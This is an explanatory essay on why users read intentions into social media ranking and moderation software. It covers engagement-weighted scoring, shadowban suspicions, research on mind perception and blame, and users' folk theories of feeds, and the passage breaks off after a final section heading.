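# How people attribute intentions to automated systems, and what that does to oversight

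## What it means to attribute an intention to an automated system

Intention attribution means explaining what a system did by a goal or motive, either the system's own or that of someone behind it. People routinely explain each other's behavior this way, and they do the same with software. For example, a woman whose posts normally get a few hundred views might post a photograph, find the next morning that only eleven people have seen it, and conclude, "they are hiding me." She suspects a shadowban, which is a restriction on the reach of a user's posts that the user isn't told about.

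Her "they" may refer to the software, as when people complain that the algorithm hates them. It may also refer to the operator, the organisation that runs the system and sets its objectives, or to someone with influence over the operator, such as an owner with political views or a government that has pressured the company. Or perhaps nobody intended anything, and the post reached few people by chance or under a rule that applies regardless of who she is.

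A user whose post does badly is likely to underestimate the role of chance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that a TikTok account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one. With swings that wide, a post can do badly without anyone having demoted it. Deliberate demotion is also hard to spot from outside, since the post still appears in followers' feeds. Narayanan concludes that demotion can pass unnoticed and that users sometimes believe in a shadowban that never happened.

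### How ranking and moderation software works

A recommender system is software that ranks or selects what each user sees. The social network X has published part of its code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through it in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from both accounts the user follows and strangers. It scores the posts, and before and after scoring it drops any that are too old, already seen by the user, or flagged for safety. Finally, it mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

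The score settles the order. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this particular user will like the post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is the weight the operator has chosen for that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists X's 2023 weights, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

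An example with invented numbers shows how much a post's ranking depends on the weights. Post A has a 4% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 2% of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30. Post B has a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a repost and 0.2% of a reply, so it scores about 0.23 and ranks below A. In August 2026, X published new weights that lowered the value of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, A falls to 0.13 and B only to 0.21, so B now ranks above A, even though the posts and the predictions about them haven't changed. The author of A loses her audience because of a decision made by people who had never heard of her.

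Li and Gao divide the formula into a forecast of how users will react and the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. Those weights depend on an earlier judgment about what the feed is for. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies tune their feeds to raise session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

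More machine learning does not remove these choices. X's January 2026 code release replaced hand-made features with learned predictions but kept the weighted sum, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The choices are also the hardest part for outsiders to see. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 dead ends, places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

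A moderation system is the rules, software and staff that remove, restrict or demote content and accounts. The software often starts with a classifier, a model that gives a post a score, say 0.83, for how likely it is to be hate speech. If the score is above a threshold, the software deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human moderator. People wrote the rule against hate speech, chose the examples the model learned from, set the threshold and decided what happens above it. Such scores now also feed into ranking, as the first Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out, so a post can lose most of its readers without anyone removing it.

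No threshold classifies every post correctly. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent post in a thousand, it will hide ten thousand out of ten million innocent posts. Each of these is an error, and nobody chose which authors it would affect. But whoever set the threshold could have estimated the total, and the operator accepted it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Over-attribution is seeing a motive behind an outcome that came from error, chance or a rule that wasn't designed to produce it. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. These probably keep appearing because hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the software counts that as a success and shows it again. A viewer could easily imagine instead that a malicious advertiser enjoys the disgust.

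Under-attribution, the opposite error, is treating an outcome as nobody's choice when people chose it or knowingly accepted it. Post A's author would make this error if she dismissed her lost audience as an unexplainable effect of the algorithm when a few employees had caused the loss by changing a number.

An effect of an automated system can be intended, it can be a side effect that someone foresaw and accepted, or it can be an error that nobody foresaw. The second case causes much of the confusion about intention. Narayanan's account of Facebook's feed, which rests partly on internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, includes all three. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". The intended effect, as the company stated it, was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The formula counted a reshare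 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, which it appears not to have wanted or expected, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

In early 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", and used the model to demote them. It worked, but people opened the app less often. After measuring this drop, Facebook deployed a weaker version to limit it. The company accepted that more of the bad posts would circulate as a side effect, though nobody there need have wanted them to.

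An effect can also move from one class to another. Once Facebook's staff knew what the reshare weight was doing, any further harm from keeping it was foreseen, even though the formula had not changed. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms, though he calls the matter debatable. His view fits the reshare case well but the 2021 decision less well, because by then the company had both versions of the model and knew the drawbacks of each.

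Saying "the algorithm did it" can mislead, whether as an accusation or an excuse. Someone who says it as an accusation attributes ill will to a formula, while someone who says it as an excuse leaves out the people who wrote the formula and read the reports on what it did.

### Beliefs and goals as a way of predicting

It is sometimes reasonable to talk about what a feed "wants", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the classic account of why this can work. It describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we skip the physics and assume that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, as we do when we predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it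 ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The strategy works on people nearly all the time, and Dennett extends it to chess computers, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground. In his later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts any system that can be predicted this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Using the stance does not commit anyone to believing that the machine contains an immaterial mind. As Theriault and Young (2014) observe, people can think of a car as having a mind of its own while understanding that real mental states might require something like a brain.

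By this standard, "the feed wants me to argue with strangers" is a decent summary of a ranker that weights a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, because it lets a user predict what will appear tomorrow. "The feed wants to hide me" also makes a testable prediction, that her next posts will reach few people too. If they do fine, the theory was a poor one. Yet even a run of correct predictions would not tell her whether anyone at the company has the goal she finds it useful to ascribe to the software. Dennett holds the stronger thesis that anything reliably and richly predictable in this way really is a believer. He admits that his arguments had persuaded few people, but we can settle who is responsible for a feed without accepting that thesis.

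The stance is less useful for handling complaints because it assumes that the system is working. When a classifier mistakes a joke for a threat, describing what the classifier wanted will not explain the mistake, and someone has to examine the score, the threshold and the training examples.

### How much mind people see

Psychologists also study mind perception, or how far people credit an entity with agency (planning, self-control) and experience (feeling). This division comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In 2,399 completed online surveys, respondents compared thirteen characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character deserved more punishment if both had caused a death.

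The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups. Experience covered eleven of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation. Agency covered the other seven, including self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for only 8%. Judgments that a character deserved punishment still correlated more strongly with Agency (0.82) than with Experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with Experience (0.85) than with Agency (0.26). God scored high on Agency and low on Experience, and users might well see a large platform's algorithm the same way. The exact figures should not carry much weight, because they come from only thirteen characters, one of them a machine, rated by volunteers who were mostly white, female and American in their political affiliations.

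*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research, which has counted one, two or three dimensions. Its four experiments, with 2,702 participants, described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening, while describing it as sentient did more to increase moral consideration for it. Participants also saw an AI described as sentient as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. People may therefore assume that a chatbot with a warm manner also has plans.

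### From a bad outcome to blame

People can see a mind in something without blaming it. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the steps that lead to blame in its Path Model of Blame. A person notices that an event has violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the person may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If an agent did, the person asks whether the agent caused it intentionally. If so, the person considers the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If not, the person asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and then whether the agent had the capacity to.

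In experiments by Malle and colleagues, people who read about bad events and could ask anything tended to ask in this order. The order also held when the researchers offered them pieces of information and gave them two seconds to accept or refuse each one. But people skip steps when they think they already know the answer. The researchers call these answers preset values, and one example is the belief that a rival always means harm. Someone who says "They are hiding me" is making this kind of judgment, assuming both an agent and an intention before anyone has established that there was an agent.

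The unintentional branch matters just as much for automated systems, because it allows for blame without a motive. An operator that never wished a user any harm may still have had a duty to check its classifier and enough staff to do so. Foreseen side effects mostly belong on this branch too, because in the model, knowing that an action may have a bad side effect is part of the capacity to prevent it.

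Software is a poor candidate for blame. In this model, an agent must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them to qualify for blame, which a weighted sum cannot do. People blame machines anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that 36% of its 199 American mock jurors put some of the fault on a generative AI system itself, although US law does not allow such a system to bear any. AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, make it more tempting to blame the machine.

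People who blame someone aloud, unlike those who only suspect them privately, are expected to give their listeners grounds, which Malle and colleagues call warrant. A later article, *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, argues that communities enforce this demand less strictly when the critic is anonymous or the exchange is online. Complaints about feeds tend to be made under those conditions.

### What oversight needs from the public

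Oversight is how users, courts, regulators and operators detect, question and correct what a system does. Much of it starts with a complaint. For a complaint to be useful, someone must notice the harm, name the party that could have acted otherwise, and ask for a remedy that fits the cause. The woman with eleven views has noticed the harm, but she probably cannot see the facts she would need to do the rest.

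| Why the post sank | What people chose | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Few of those who saw it reacted | The general design of the feed, nothing about this post | None for the post; perhaps another feed setting |
| The weights favour replies, and it drew few | The weights | A change to the weights, or public reasons for them |
| A classifier wrongly scored it as abusive | The threshold, and with it some number of errors | An appeal, and a check on the error rate |
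| Someone ordered a restriction on her account | The restriction itself | Reversal, and an account of who ordered it and why |

It is hard to name the right party to blame, partly because that party is usually a company. In an interview with Aghapour, in *Blame Series Bonus*, Malle agreed that the psychological mechanisms of blame are tuned for judging individual human beings, since people learn them only in that setting. People can picture a villainous owner or algorithm more easily than a weight that one team chose and a second team left unchanged.

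The law can make platforms disclose some of what users cannot see. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose their main recommender parameters in plain language. It also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Regulators can demand that these largest platforms explain the design and logic of their recommenders, and vetted researchers can apply for data that is not public. The act does not mention source code by name, but Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in it that would rule out a request for it.

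## Why people see a purpose behind automated decisions

The woman whose photograph reached eleven people had an explanation by the next morning, though she had never seen any ranking code. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people quickly infer an intention behind an event, mostly using cartoons, robots and gambling games. Several of the causes they found are present in social media feeds.

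### Motives in moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 women students a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them only to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. All but one of the women described living beings, nearly always people. The exception described geometric shapes, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. Nineteen of the women told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

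Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle in words such as aggressive, mean or bullying. Once people assume a shape has a character, then, they largely agree on what it is. These viewers agreed even when their own stories had the other two shapes provoking the triangle. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the triangle's movements: it landed more of the blows, drove the small triangle back and went on hitting after its opponent had stopped moving. They showed the film backwards to a third group of 44, and all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more.

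People can read a motive from movement alone, without a face or a voice. But Heider and Simmel had arranged the movement in their film. Their list of scenes describes the triangles as fighting and chasing, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. A viewer who saw a bully was wrong about a piece of cardboard but roughly right about the scene the film-makers had staged. When a user reads a motive into a bad week on a feed, it may be that nobody arranged the pattern.

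### When people humanise things and when they don't

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some nonhuman things, crediting them with beliefs, desires and intentions, but not others. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the case. The second, which they call effectance motivation, is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. The third is a lack of social connection, which would lead lonely people to find company in objects.

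The evidence linking loneliness to anthropomorphism has weakened. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated an earlier study with 885 Americans and found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphise gadgets, pets or supernatural beings more. The result doesn't rule the effect out, because many participants gave the lowest possible ratings and measures meant to capture the same tendency correlated poorly. The same data supported the effectance explanation, since participants anthropomorphised gadgets more when they felt less able to control them.

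Researchers who study anthropomorphism don't agree on what they are measuring. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review that found seven definitions of the term across 57 studies. Some experiments count the words people use that imply intention, while others ask people directly whether a gadget has a mind. Someone who says "it hates me" about a printer might score high on the first measure and zero on the second.

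### Unpredictable machines

The psychologist Adam Waytz has done much of the research on effectance. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which participants watched marbles that an electromagnet could move. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who didn't control it used intentional language significantly more often.

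Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested whether people are more likely to attribute minds to technology when it behaves unpredictably. In a survey, people who reported more computer malfunctions also tended to say that their computers seemed to have minds. This alone proves little, since people who think of a computer as moody may also remember more of its crashes. Three further studies therefore compared gadgets and robots that behaved predictably with ones that didn't. Participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain regions associated with thinking about minds also became more active when participants evaluated the unpredictable ones, which suggests that they weren't just using a figure of speech.

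In another of these studies, all participants watched videos of a robot, but only some were paid to predict what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphised the robot more. People who earn their living from a feed are in a similar position, because they have to guess what it will do with their next post.

Humanising a thing also seems to make it feel more manageable. Waytz and colleagues had participants write about a set of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, describing two as if they had minds and the other two objectively. Afterwards, participants felt that they understood the humanised ones better and could better predict what they would do. Waytz leaves open whether they were right. Dennett argued for the intentional stance on the grounds that it yields good predictions, but this experiment measured only confidence. A user who decides that the feed dislikes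 her may feel more able to predict it without predicting it any better.

Her predictions may even get worse. Other research that Waytz reviews found that describing the stock market as if it were a person makes people expect its trends to continue. A user who thinks the feed has turned against her would likewise expect her next posts to do badly, even though an unusually bad result is usually followed by a better one just by chance.

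### Bad outcomes

Unpredictability can't be the whole explanation, because people rarely claim that an algorithm is deliberately making them popular. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), Carey Morewedge tested whether people attribute bad outcomes to an agent more readily than good ones. Some of the experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether the proposals came from a person or a computer. They more often believed they were playing with a person when the offers were unusually bad than when they were unusually good. This held even when the human partners had no financial stake in the game, so participants weren't simply reasoning that a greedy person would keep the money.

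In other experiments, participants gambled, knowing that wins and losses were equally likely, and judged whether another participant with no stake in the result had influenced it. They suspected influence most after losses. *When Bad Things Happen*, a Carnegie Mellon University news release on the research, reports that this pattern held whether participants had expected to win or to lose, so surprise can't explain it.

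Morewedge argues that blaming someone else is more satisfying than blaming oneself or chance. Waytz gives an explanation that depends less on self-interest, which is that bad outcomes call for more explaining than good ones. Evidence from infants seems to favour a more basic cause than protecting one's pride. Hamlin and Baron, in *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (2014), found that six-month-olds attributed agency to a mechanical claw when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one.

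People can also become suspicious of an outcome that benefits them, if it seems too generous. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for parking in an unfamiliar area. In the scenario, one of five robots, or a man, points out an empty space and, in half the cases, also offers $10 to anyone who takes it. The unexplained $10 led participants to attribute more mind to whoever made the offer and to suspect more hidden motives and risks. An unexpected outcome with no good reason given can therefore be enough to raise suspicion, even if it does no harm.

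### Why feeds invite suspicion

A ranked feed is unpredictable to the people who post on it, because they can't see how it scores their posts and the operator can change the weights overnight. It also sometimes harms them, as when they lose an audience or an income. A user can't test whether there was a purpose behind a result, because she can't show the same photograph to the same people again as if for the first time. The experiments varied unpredictability and harm separately, using robots and games, so it is an inference that their effects add up on a real platform, though it seems a fairly safe one.

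The harm also looks selective. In a small experiment, *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) found that people attributed more agency to a robot when it seemed to fail from lack of effort than from lack of ability. When one user's post disappears from view while her friend's reaches as many people as usual, the feed seems able to show her post but unwilling to.

These causes also help explain under-attribution. The participants who controlled the marbles had little need to think about intentions. Similarly, a user with a steady, pleasant feed has little reason to ask what it is for, even though the operator chose the weights behind that feed too.

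### Describing a system as autonomous or sentient

What people hear about a system also affects how much mind they see in it. In experiments on autonomy and sentience, Pauketat and colleagues used an invented assistant called Corion that does calculations and searches for information. In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act completely independently. For example, when a cool breeze blew in, Corion switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind. The other half read that it could do none of this. In the second, some participants read that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and others read that it felt nothing.

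The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What participants judged | Autonomous or not (254 people) | Sentient or not (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Corion has the other capacity (sentience or autonomy) | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| AI in general is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
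| Considerations of fairness apply to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Advanced AI should be banned | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The descriptions strongly changed what people believed about Corion but had much less effect on their opinions of AI in general. Two larger experiments then combined the descriptions. Autonomy again made AI seem more harmful, but in the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, it accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation. Sentience no longer affected perceived harm. It raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues calculate an average effect across all outcomes and experiments of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. The large effects on beliefs about Corion's own mind considerably raise both averages.

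### Changing only the words

Many critics worry about everyday verbs like "thinks" and "decides", which are subtler than claims of sentience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that treating machines as humanlike could shift responsibility away from the organisations that design and deploy them. It also calls for more controlled research on whether the framing has such effects.

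Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommender systems, written in either humanlike or plain language. For example, recommenders were "smart engines" that make predictions in the humanlike version and sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions in the plain one. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including some that asked them to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for a harm.

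The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When the data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For recommenders alone, it favoured little or no effect on 10, including how responsible participants held the developer and the AI. Participants did not hold companies noticeably more responsible when the wording named them as the ones who act.

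That is good evidence against a large immediate effect, and Hou and colleagues cite two earlier null results, one on trust in AI systems and one on labelling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable". The responsibility result is harder to interpret. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and became much more pessimistic about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing, yet their rankings of users and developers hardly moved either. Perhaps short texts of any kind rarely change whom people hold responsible, or the ranking questions were too blunt to detect a change. The study also took place in a single sitting, so it could not measure any effect of reading such language for years.

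The results for Corion and for the articles are compatible because Pauketat and colleagues told people that a system had new abilities, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the phrasing. An operator that advertises an AI agent as fully independent is making a claim about its abilities, so it should expect a reaction more like the one to Corion.

### A mind in the software or a motive in the company

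Seeing a mind in software and seeing a motive in the company behind it are separate judgments, and most of the experiments measured only one. A man can shout that his laptop hates him without suspecting its manufacturer of anything, and a user who regards the software as a dumb tool can still believe that its owner ordered staff to bury her posts.

The gadget studies by Waytz and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, like the judgments of Corion, are about whether people see a mind in the thing itself. They help explain why people say that the algorithm hates them, but not why they suspect a company. Morewedge's experiments come closer to explaining that suspicion, because participants judged whether a person was involved. Bad offers made them less inclined to think they were dealing with a computer. If this also applies to moderation, a user whose post is removed should be quicker to suspect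 a moderator or an executive than a classifier.

Research on suspicious offers has more directly separated suspicion of a machine from suspicion of the person behind it. Lebrun and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, some participants suspected a person who might be controlling the robot remotely rather than the robot itself. In another study, a human or robot salesperson offered a car at a discount of about 5% or 85%. When the salesperson was described as autonomous, participants were more suspicious of both the salesperson and the manager.

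People who see more of a mind in something don't always suspect it of more malice. In the parking experiment, participants who rated the one making the offer as more intentional, on a scale that included "rational" and "intelligent", suspected fewer hidden motives and risks. Participants who rated it as more creepy or uncanny were more suspicious.

When several motives are possible, people may also assume the worst one. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* describes an experiment in which 323 participants read stories about characters with several motives and tended to expect the characters to act on the worst one. People are also more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, which philosophers and psychologists call the "side-effect effect". Both findings concern individual people. If they hold for companies, a user who learns that a platform tolerated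 some harm to keep its traffic may well conclude that it wanted the harm.

### How suspicions spread

Few users reach these judgments alone. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how ideas about AI circulate, using millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. They describe how journalists, professionals and users promote competing frames, or ready-made ways of interpreting AI, such as seeing an AI system as a passive tool or as something closer to a humanlike coworker. People adopt frames partly to keep up with new information and to assign responsibility, and can then use them by default. A user whose post gets little attention may therefore explain it with a frame they already held.

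Comparisons with other users can make an automated decision seem deliberate. Suppose a user compares view counts with a friend who has a similar account. They will nearly always find a gap, because audience sizes vary so widely from post to post, but the similarity of their accounts makes the gap seem to need a reason. A screenshot of a low count has the same weakness as evidence, because it shows that few people saw the post but not why.

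Public complaints are also a poor sample of users' experiences. Suppose 1,000 people post on the same day and 100 of them get an unusually small audience by chance alone. If 30 of those 100 share a screenshot, and only 9 of the other 900 mention their numbers, then 77% of the reports will show a problem that affected 10% of users. The reports can all be accurate, because people with ordinary results have less reason to post about them. The ranking formula may widen the gap if it gives replies a heavy weight, since a post that asks "is anyone else being hidden?" is likely to attract them.

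Advice from creators can seem to confirm that a platform has shadowbanned someone. If a creator tells followers to delete a failed post, wait a day and drop certain hashtags, those who try it will usually do better next time, because most posts do better than an unusually bad one. They can conclude that the advice lifted a shadowban, while those who see no improvement can conclude that theirs is harder to lift.

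Passing on such a warning can still be sensible, because a user who believes a false rumour about a forbidden hashtag loses only the use of that hashtag, while one who ignores a true rumour might lose her audience. Users who compare their results could even discover a real restriction, provided they include the ordinary results as well as the alarming ones.

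## What users think feeds and moderation systems are trying to do

The experiments with robots, marbles and gambling games show how readily people infer intentions, but not what users believe about the feeds and moderation systems they deal with every day. Researchers have studied these beliefs mostly by interviewing users or reading their posts. They call them folk theories, which are informal beliefs about how a system works and what it is for, held by people without inside knowledge.

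That definition covers two kinds of belief. "Posts with photographs reach fewer people" is about mechanism, or how the system arrives at a result. "They bury photographs so that we'll pay for advertising" is about motive. The woman whose photograph reached eleven people could hold either belief without the other.

### Ten theories about Facebook's feed

In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their News Feed. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes the tool the researchers built, which showed each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted. Fewer than half of the participants had known that an algorithm chose the posts. When asked how they thought it did so, participants came up with ten theories.

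| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The feed shows more of the people you interact with |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a photo or video |
| Narcissus | The feed favours people who are like you |
| Original content | Your own photo travels further than one you reshare |
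| Control panel | Hiding things and changing settings shapes the feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | The feed holds back some posts from people who post constantly |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra exposure |
| Randomness | The feed picks some of a friend's posts at random |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful, perceptive and ultimately unknowable |

Nine of these describe mechanisms. The Eye of Providence comes closest to describing an agent, but it attributes knowledge to Facebook more than purpose. One man concluded from the liberal posts in his feed that Facebook could tell what his politics were. He could believe that without thinking Facebook wanted to do anything about them.

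The task probably explains why motives came up so rarely. Participants were looking at which friends had dropped out of their feeds, so they needed to explain why one post had appeared and another hadn't. A company's desire for advertising revenue applies to every post, so it can't explain the difference. When the researchers asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants drew on only two of the theories, personal engagement and control panel, and eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it.

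According to *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018), people keep a folk theory largely because it is useful. A theory that helps someone reach the audience they want is good enough, whether or not it is correct. The study's 28 interviewees, aged 19 to 25, drew their theories from several sources on and off the platform, and some changed their theories much more readily than others. Psychological research reviewed in the paper suggests that folk theories are often fragmentary and that one person can hold several at once. A user may therefore explain one odd result by her own clicks and the next by the company's greed, and the theory she gives an interviewer will depend on the question.

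### Asking about motives directly

In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) asked 40 people recruited on Reddit, among other things, what the goals and motivations of recommender systems were. Participants, who reported using these systems for nearly five hours a day on average, talked readily about advertising, paid promotion and attempts to sell them more. One reasoned that a service funded by subscriptions will try to make sure you enjoy it, while one funded by advertising may show you things that grab your attention but aren't good for you.

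The interviewers also asked why the system made recommendations that participants found irrelevant or annoying. Ghori and colleagues sorted the answers into eight groups, and only one, advertising and marketing, involved a motive. Otherwise, participants thought that they had clicked on something by accident, that a relative was using the same account, that their mood had changed, that the system didn't have enough information about them yet, or that it wasn't very good. Counting the groups doesn't show how many people gave each answer. Still, these people didn't suspect a motive behind every bad result, even though the interviewers had raised the subject. A dull film suggestion does little harm, and they might have been more suspicious if they had lost an audience.

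Researchers in Germany interviewed 30 internet users and found five folk theories about algorithms. Three were about how algorithms work: by responding to a user's own behaviour, favouring what is popular and sorting people into categories. The fourth was about the economic aims behind algorithms. The fifth was that algorithms can think, and that those on different platforms communicate with each other. The researchers then turned the theories into 19 statements and put them to 331 people, using quotas to match the German population by age, gender and education. All but the fifth were common in this broader group.

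This is better evidence than interviews alone that many people believe in a commercial motive. It probably overstates how often they think about that motive, because agreeing with a printed statement is easier than coming up with one.

In another study, a researcher interviewed 30 Indian users in 2024, most of them from the upper middle class in Delhi, and avoided the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions. Most participants brought it up themselves. They explained their feeds by their own activity, their friends' activity and sometimes private messages or conversations they thought the app had overheard. Some said the whole system existed to make money for the owners or to get people shopping in the middle of the night. A few said that users alone determine what they see and shouldn't blame the platform. Holding users solely responsible is under-attribution, because it leaves out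 the people who decided which behaviour the feed would count and how much.

### Exploitation or indifference

*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates users' beliefs about companies' motives from their beliefs about how the algorithm works. In 2024, the researchers held seven workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or PTSD. Participants believed that companies deliberately exploit people's attention to make money, which the researchers call the "theory of corporate intentions." They thought the algorithm does this by using every interaction to keep people engaged, at the expense of their well-being (the "theory of engagement abuse").

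Milton and colleagues describe these as beliefs in malicious intentions, but in most of the quotes participants make a milder accusation. One said that companies "know their algorithm is addictive", and another that feeds "prioritize attention and engagement over users’ well-being". Both describe harm that a company foresees and accepts for the sake of something else, as Facebook did when it weakened its model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world". Neither says that the company wants its users to suffer. The difference matters for blame, but it is hard to tell from these workshops which accusation participants meant, because the researchers kept only paraphrased notes of the discussions and photographs of what participants made.

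The same participants also had a theory based on indifference rather than ill intent. They thought that feeds can't recognize the emotional weight of a post, so a heavy video can come up first thing and spoil the day. One said that whether users click on something out of love or hate, platforms "don’t care either way". A user could hold both this theory and the theory of exploitation without contradiction.

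Once participants had decided what a platform's motive was, it affected how they saw the platform's efforts to help. Some platforms show messages suggesting that users stop scrolling or take a break. One participant found these "very patronizing because it was from the platform", while another found similar messages helpful when they came from creators. The users who most distrust an operator may therefore give it little credit for protective features.

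### Spotify as a friend or a machine

Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 Spotify users in Costa Rica, then held four focus groups in which they asked 22 others to draw how the service works (*Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, 2020). Some drew a figure with a face, arms and legs, and talked about Spotify as a "buddy" who watches what you do so he can recommend music. Others drew boxes and circles, and talked about a machine that improves if you train it. One woman described deleting unwanted songs and telling the service "Not this".

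People who held either theory said Spotify used listening habits, moods and the characteristics of the music, but they disagreed about how it combined them. Those who personified it mostly thought it recommended what similar people liked, while those who saw a machine thought it was narrowing its recommendations to fit them as individuals. So people who personified the service still had a theory of how it worked.

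It didn't make them hostile, either. Most participants were satisfied, heavy users, and those who saw the app as a watchful buddy tended to accept being watched in exchange for good recommendations. But one of them, Maria, said "he wants us to be friends because he is making money", and added that he felt nothing behind his smile. Her "he" refers to both the app and the company, like the "they" of the woman with eleven views, so she describes an ordinary commercial aim as a friend's insincerity.

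People also find it hard to stop humanising these systems. When a focus group described Spotify as a stalker, one member objected that she didn't want to humanise it, but the alternative she proposed, "an online hacker", is also a person.

Siles and colleagues connect these theories to Costa Rican ideas about friendship and public behaviour. Users criticised unwanted recommendations in the terms they would use for an annoying acquaintance. Some also linked their theory to their profession. When one participant described Spotify as a social being, an engineering student asked whether she was studying arts. But this link was not a rule, since some engineers in the sample personified Spotify and some artists saw it as a system.

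### Motives in a public argument

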